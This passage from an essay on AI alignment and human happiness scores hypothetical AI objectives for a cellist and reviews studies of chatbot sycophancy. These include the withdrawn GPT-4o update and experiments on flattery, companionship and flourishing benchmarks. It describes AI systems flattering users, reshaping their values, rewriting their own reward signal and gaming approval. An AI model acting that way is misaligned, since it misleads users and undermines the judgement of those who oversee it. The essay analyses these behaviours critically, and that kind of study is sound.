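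To score the policies, we can give a bodily sensation a merit of 1, and music and playing it well a merit of 1.5 each. A false pleasure counts for a fifth of its amount. If Marta knew the facts and judged by her own standards, she would stand by a tenth of the pleasure from stimulation, all the pleasure in the sound of the cello, and all the pleasure from practising.

| Target | Stimulation | Flattery | Help | Policy selected |
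|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure, however it arises | 100 | 60 | 30 | Stimulation |
| Pleasure that fits its object | 100 | 90 | 45 | Stimulation |
| Pleasure in what is real | 100 | 20 | 30 | Stimulation |
| Pleasure that is informed and her own | 10 | 10 | 30 | Help |

In the third row, the discount for falsity rules out the flattery but not the stimulation, because nothing Marta enjoys when stimulated is unreal, as with the surgeon's electrode. A system with this target would therefore be honest with her but still stimulate her brain.

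Lowering the merit of a sensation to 0.25 reduces the score for stimulation in the second row to 25, but the system then chooses flattery, which scores 90. Flattery scores high because Marta is pleased about playing well, which deserves pleasure, and this target doesn't depend on whether she actually plays well. If we adjust for both merit and truth, stimulation scores 25, flattery 30 and help 45, so the system helps her practise.

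Even this combination works only while the stimulation is fairly weak. At 200 units a week, stimulation would score 50 and win again. Any fixed discount short of total has this weakness, for the same reason that the oyster's total pleasure eventually exceeds Haydn's. People rarely face offers on that scale, but a system as powerful as those Bostrom worries about could make them. To prevent this, the rule would have to discount such pleasure completely or cap how much of it counts, and either change might also deny Marta any credit for a warm bath.

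Under the last target, whether the system should help Marta depends on what she happens to care about. If she would gladly endorse the euphoria after thinking it over, the system should stimulate her brain instead.

### Changing the person to fit the target

Each target also requires the system to find out something about Marta, and each gives it a way to succeed by changing her.

| Target | What the system must find out | How it could succeed by changing her |
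|---|---|---|
| Pleasure, however it arises | How good she feels | Act on her brain |
| Pleasure that fits its object | What she is pleased about, and what that merits | Persuade her that wonderful things have happened |
| Pleasure in what is real | What she is pleased about, and whether it is so | Make her ecstatic about easy truths, such as being able to play one note |
| Pleasure that is informed and her own | How she would judge her life if she knew the facts, and whether her standards are her own | Reshape her standards without leaving obvious signs |

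Finding out how good Marta feels is already difficult. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems that detect emotions from faces, voices and bodily signals. Outward expressions can mislead these systems because people hide what they feel. Heart rate and brain activity are harder to fake, but a model trained on one set of brain recordings may not work well on another. Yin and colleagues want systems to track each person's beliefs, goals and feelings over long periods, and to aim at lasting well-being. This would help a system detect a hangover, but not determine whether lasting bliss from an electrode was good for Marta.

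The last target depends on how Marta would judge her life if she knew the truth, which nobody can observe directly while she is deceived. The surest way to find out is to tell her, so a cautious system has a reason to be honest. But a system confident that she wouldn't mind being deceived could keep flattering her. It could also change her attitude until she didn't mind. As the philosopher David Chalmers warns, in a remark that Muehlhauser and Helm quote, an advanced AI might fulfil our values by changing them.

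Tomasik (2014) describes a similar problem in an AI system that could rewrite its code to always report the highest possible reward. If the system evaluates this change by the reward it would report afterwards, the change rates very highly, but if it uses its present goals, it should refuse, because it would stop pursuing them. Tomasik thinks people refuse the experience machine for the same reason. Once inside, they would be untroubled, but by their present standards they would be neglecting their families and the rest of the world.

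We could also require the system to judge any change in Marta by the standards she had before it. This would rule out rewiring her to adore stimulation, but it might also rule out a good education, since people often come to care about things that once bored or shocked them. And the system could still change her greatly through many small steps, each acceptable by the standards she held the day before. So it also needs to consider whether she has had a fair chance to reflect along the way, which is hard to judge when the system supplies much of what she reads and hears.

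### Promoting only what every position approves

A cautious designer might avoid choosing between the four positions by having the system promote only happiness that counts as good under all of them. This happiness would feel good, have a worthy object, rest on truth, and have the person's informed approval by her own standards. The designer could give each policy the lowest of its four scores, so that stimulation and flattery get 10 and help gets 30. This assumes that the four scales are comparable, which is doubtful, but the combined target would be harder for the system to exploit than any single one, because the system would have to satisfy all four at once.

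If hedonism is true, however, the method makes Marta lose 70 units of pleasure a week for the sake of conditions that make no difference to how well her life goes. We can think of the method as insurance against hedonism being false, and people will disagree about whether it is worth the lost pleasure.

The method can also be paternalistic. Marta may want to spend an evening watching television she knows is terrible. Few philosophers would rank this among the worthiest things to enjoy, but a system that always directed her back to her cello would be insufferable. The proposal is more attractive if it limits only what the system tries to bring about unasked. The system then should not interfere with pleasures she chose for herself, which would respect Hibbard's request that machines leave us alone.

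A more serious problem is that newborns, calves and people with advanced dementia cannot form a considered judgment of their lives, so their pleasures would never pass the fourth test. Suppose a man with advanced dementia is delighted every afternoon because he thinks his late wife is coming to tea. His joy also depends on a false belief, so a system that followed the rule strictly would treat it as hardly worth protecting. A kind nurse would probably let him lay the table.

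We could drop the fourth test for anyone who cannot reflect, and perhaps relax the test for truth as well. But then the system could make its job easier by taking away people's ability to reflect. To prevent this, the exemption would have to exclude anyone whose inability the system caused.

Misery needs separate treatment from happiness, since few people think a mother's grief matters less because the news of her son's death was false. The system should count misery in full, whatever caused it and whatever it is about. But minimising misery can't be its only aim. Muehlhauser and Helm note that a machine told to minimise human suffering might painlessly kill everyone.

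### Preferences and several goods

Another approach is to give people what they want, whether or not it makes them happy. If Marta wants to *play* the cello well, flattery and stimulation both fail, because neither improves her playing. This approach allows for individual differences, since someone who wanted only bliss could have it. But choices are an unreliable guide to what people enjoy. The cocaine users, for example, kept pressing a button they called worthless. Muehlhauser and Helm also argue that people's desires are inconsistent and conflict with those of others, so it might be easier for a powerful machine to rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground than to satisfy the desires they already have.

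Muehlhauser and Helm prefer to start from what people *would* want if they knew more, had more of the desires they wish they had, and had acquired their desires in ways they approve of. Mary, for example, wants cake but wishes she didn't. This approach might remove some of the inconsistencies in people's desires, and it would let their values improve instead of fixing them when someone switches on the machine. Muehlhauser and Helm admit that nobody knows which procedure to use, whose values to include, or how far different people would come to agree. An ideally informed Marta might also want to study counterpoint all day, which the actual Marta would hate.

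Heylighen thinks that any attempt to write down a complete measure of value will fail. People's values are too numerous and too dependent on context, they are often unconscious, and no computer could evaluate all their interactions. He draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits rather than maximizing a single one.

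For Marta, the limits might be at least 20 units of pleasure a week, at least five hours a week with friends, and no serious false beliefs about her own life. Constant stimulation would leave her no time for friends, and flattery would give her false beliefs, so each fails a limit. Help with practising can meet all three. More euphoria cannot make up for losing her friends, so this approach avoids the trouble with fixed discounts. But somebody must set the limits, and each is still a measure that a system could exploit, for instance by hiring people to act as her friends.

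*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) also rejects a single measure. Its authors include researchers at universities and at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper argues that AI systems should remain safe while actively supporting human flourishing, which it takes to include health, satisfaction with life, meaning, character and close relationships. It warns that training systems on people's preferences does not necessarily promote these goods, but also that a system with hidden ideas about the good life could push people towards those ideas and present this as kindness.

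They answer that people and communities should decide for themselves what a system promotes. One person might want it just to follow instructions, while another asks it to hold her to her long-term goals. They call the second arrangement consented guidance, as opposed to "technocratic imposition", where someone else chooses the goals. This distinction works well for Marta if she asks the system to nag her about practising. The distinction is less helpful if a system has shaped the wishes it is carrying out, and it offers little to the newborn or the man with dementia, who cannot consent.

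*Positive Alignment* proposes a research programme rather than a tested method, and it does not settle what a system should do if Marta understands all three policies and calmly asks for the electrode. Synofzik refused a similar request partly because evidence was lacking. If the euphoria were known to be harmless to Marta, the system would still have to decide whether her request was reason enough to grant it.

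## What happened when AI systems were trained to please people

Companies already train chatbots partly on whether people like the answers. This target is cruder than any of those in Marta's case, because a thumbs-up shows only that a user approved of an answer, not that she enjoyed it or benefited from it. But hundreds of millions of people use these systems, so researchers can check whether answers that please people also benefit them in practice.

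### How approval enters the training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers first train a model to imitate good answers written by people or by earlier models. They then have it write several responses to a prompt and score each one with reward signals for whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Finally, they adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

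Whether training encourages flattery depends largely on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose Daniel asks a chatbot whether he was right to miss his brother's wedding because of an old quarrel, and he wasn't. An honest answer scores 8 on the company's main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If approval makes up a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores 7.2 overall and the flattering one 5.8. If approval makes up half, the honest answer scores 6 and the flattering one 7, so training will make flattering answers more common even though nobody at the company intended it.

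### The withdrawn update

Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

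In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to hold back future models for behaviour problems even when users rated them well.

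OpenAI already had a written policy against sycophancy, the researchers' term for excessive agreement and flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, said that an entire section of its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, was about avoiding it (Fortune, 2025). The policy did not do much to prevent sycophancy once the training rewarded something else.

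The episode is good evidence that users' approval can differ from what a company wants. It is weaker evidence about happiness, because OpenAI's account doesn't include measurements of how users felt or how their lives went. Approval isn't a reliable sign of pleasure either. For example, if a chatbot encourages a woman's fury at her sister, she may give it a thumbs-up and feel worse than before.

### Being told that you were right

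Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments to measure what flattery does to people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first checked how common flattery is in AI models. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts in which the forum's readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, yet the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases. Across a wider range of requests for advice, including some that mentioned deception or illegal acts, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

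The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the critical version, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75 per cent of the letters from people who had read criticism contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 per cent of those from people who had read flattery.

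Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies as 9 to 15 per cent better in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "honest". Flattery affected their judgement equally whether the tone was warm or neutral, and whether they were told that a person or an AI had written the reply.

Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. In the live conversations, nobody independent had judged who was at fault. Some participants may have been in the right, and a chatbot that persuaded them of this would have corrected a mistake. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, because other people had already judged them.

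The experiment measured people's intentions and their opinions of themselves, not their happiness. Refusing to apologise is bad for the person who deserves the apology, whatever it does for the person who refuses. Researchers need to follow people for longer to learn whether flattery is bad for the user too.

### Three weeks with a flatterer

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Each participant either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. People with the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations than those with the neutral or challenging one. But they reported being slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral group did (5.51 versus 5.70 on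 a seven-point scale).

People in the flattering group spent as much time with others as the neutral group did, so they had not withdrawn from anyone. The researchers think that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 in the flattering group. This explanation is plausible, but the drop in satisfaction was small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure rather than a main one.

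Participants also felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot as the weeks went by, although it kept no record of earlier conversations and so could not have been getting to know them better. If a participant was pleased that the chatbot had come to know her well over three weeks, her pleasure was false in the same way as the tennis fan's pleasure in meeting Federer's double, but any pleasure she took in the kind words themselves was not false, because she really did read them.

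In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots unlabelled and choose which to continue with. A majority, 54.6 per cent, chose the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So people want different things from a chatbot, and a company that followed the majority would give everyone the flattering one.

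### Companionship for a month

In one of the first large trials of extended chatbot use, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

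On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the study, but they also socialised slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so either change could have come from the time of year. People who talked for longer each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. However, participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose marriage was failing that month might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

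The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable, but their results are mixed, and a friendlier design was not consistently worse for people. For the same amount of use, people who discussed personal topics were a little lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. People who used either of the chatbot's voices were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though this advantage faded with heavy use.

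Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025) controlled friendliness more precisely. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that produces relationship-seeking replies, full of personality, humour and claims about feelings. They made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to extremely warm, by adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

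At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was only 4 points. Yet people grew sadder each week about ending their conversations, and their sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. These versions also raised people's interest in having an AI companion in future by about 6 points. A moderately warm version was the most popular and created the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off.

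Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", as Berridge found in rats. About 23 per cent of participants came to like their chatbot less while growing sadder about parting from it. Roughly one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one. But sadness at the end of a conversation is not quite Berridge's "wanting", which a person may not notice. The sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose their daily chats, and people can reasonably be sad to lose something they like a little less than they used to.

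The researchers also measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on any of these measures compared with the colder ones. People who discussed emotional topics ended up in very slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation.

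A quantitative hedonist might therefore judge the relationship-seeking chatbot fairly leniently. It improved people's mood after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the colder versions did, and it did no measurable harm to their health. She would count people's greater sadness when conversations ended against it. Her main worry would be that people might give up better pleasures for the chatbot, and a trial of ten minutes a day provides little evidence about that. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a more recent study that followed people who continued to use social chatbots, reports almost no direct link between companionship with a chatbot and later well-being, and attributes the harm it finds to people having less contact with one another.

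These trials also show a weakness in training on approval. Companies usually collect users' preferences after a single conversation, when a relationship-seeking model is at its most appealing. Even if a company cared only about how much people enjoyed its chatbot, it would do better to ask them again a month later.

### What developers say they want instead

OpenAI's response to the failed update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes ChatGPT's goal as helping people explore ideas, make decisions and imagine possibilities. It does not say that the company wanted to make users happy. It adds that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users. This approach is closest to the idea of giving people what they want for their own projects. It respects individual differences, but it doesn't settle what to do when the person wants flattery.

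Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, developed constitutional AI, a training method that relies less on users' approval. As Laukkonen and colleagues describe it, a model criticises its own answers using written principles, and engineers use the results to train it. Anthropic has also trained its models to have traits such as curiosity and honesty. A model trained to be honest should not tell Daniel that he was right to miss the wedding, however much he would enjoy hearing it. Its makers may want this because they think lying to people is wrong, even if they don't think happiness based on a lie is worth less.

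Laukkonen and colleagues doubt that companies can solve the problem by forbidding one bad behaviour after another, often after the harm is done. They propose aiming at flourishing instead, which requires a way to measure it.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests models with 1,229 questions about seven areas of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Happiness here covers how people usually feel and how satisfied they are with their lives. Other language models, instructed to act as experts in each area, grade the open-ended answers. The best of the 28 models scored 72 out of 100, and models did worst on faith, character and meaning.

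The benchmark combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the seventh root, so that a high score for happiness cannot easily make up for a very low one for relationships. A model that scored 90 in six areas and 10 in the other would have an ordinary average of 79 but a geometric mean of 66.

The choice of areas is harder to defend. Tyler VanderWeele, whose research supplied most of them, chose goods that nearly everyone wants for their own sake, but he included financial stability because it helps to sustain the others. He considered religious community a path to flourishing rather than part of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because surveys found that religious people tend to flourish more in other ways. That is evidence that faith helps people gain other goods, but the benchmark scores faith and money alongside goods that people want for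 their own sake, so it counts some benefits twice.

Adding faith did not satisfy everyone who cares about it. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) argues that leading models give kind and safe answers but cannot reason well within a particular religious outlook. It calls for measures based on "more particular accounts" of flourishing. A secular user might want the opposite. Both benchmarks grade what a model writes, so a model could score 100 without improving anyone's life.

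The measures in these studies fit different accounts of what makes happiness good, and some do not measure happiness at all.

| Measure | What it records | Account it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up ratings (OpenAI) | Approval of one answer | People's good is getting what they want |
| Willingness to apologise (Cheng and colleagues) | How people mean to treat others | None, since it concerns conduct |
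| Satisfaction with social life (Ibrahim and colleagues) | A person's own verdict | Sumner's, without his two conditions |
| Loneliness (Fang and colleagues) | A feeling of isolation | Only felt experience counts |
| Mood after a conversation (Kirk and colleagues) | How good a person feels | Only felt experience counts |
| Flourishing score (Hilliard and colleagues) | Quality of advice in seven areas | There are several goods |

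### Flattery that does no further harm

None of these studies measured whether a person's happiness is true or deserved. A hedonist would also count nearly all the harms they report, such as damaged friendships, loneliness and dependence. If flattery gives Daniel 5 units of pleasure and the continued quarrel takes away 20, he is worse off on any of the four positions.

To separate the positions, we need a case where flattery does no harm later. Suppose Daniel's brother has died, nobody else remembers the wedding, and the chatbot's assurance lets Daniel enjoy thinking well of himself for the rest of his life. A quantitative hedonist would say that the chatbot did him a favour. Someone who thinks happiness must rest on what is real would say that it gave him very little. If only the worth of the object matters, his pleasure counts in full, because having acted rightly is a good thing to be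 pleased about, even though he didn't. Sumner would ask how Daniel would feel about his contentment if he knew the truth.

Trials of three or four weeks that rely on people's own reports could test Sumner's condition, though they cannot show which of these answers is correct. At the end of a trial, researchers could tell participants that the chatbot had been instructed to agree with them, show them what a neutral one would have said, and ask them to rate the same conversations again. If the ratings hardly changed, Sumner would have little reason to discount participants' enjoyment. If they fell sharply, he could say that the flattery had been worth much less to participants than they thought, while a hedonist would reply that they had still enjoyed it.
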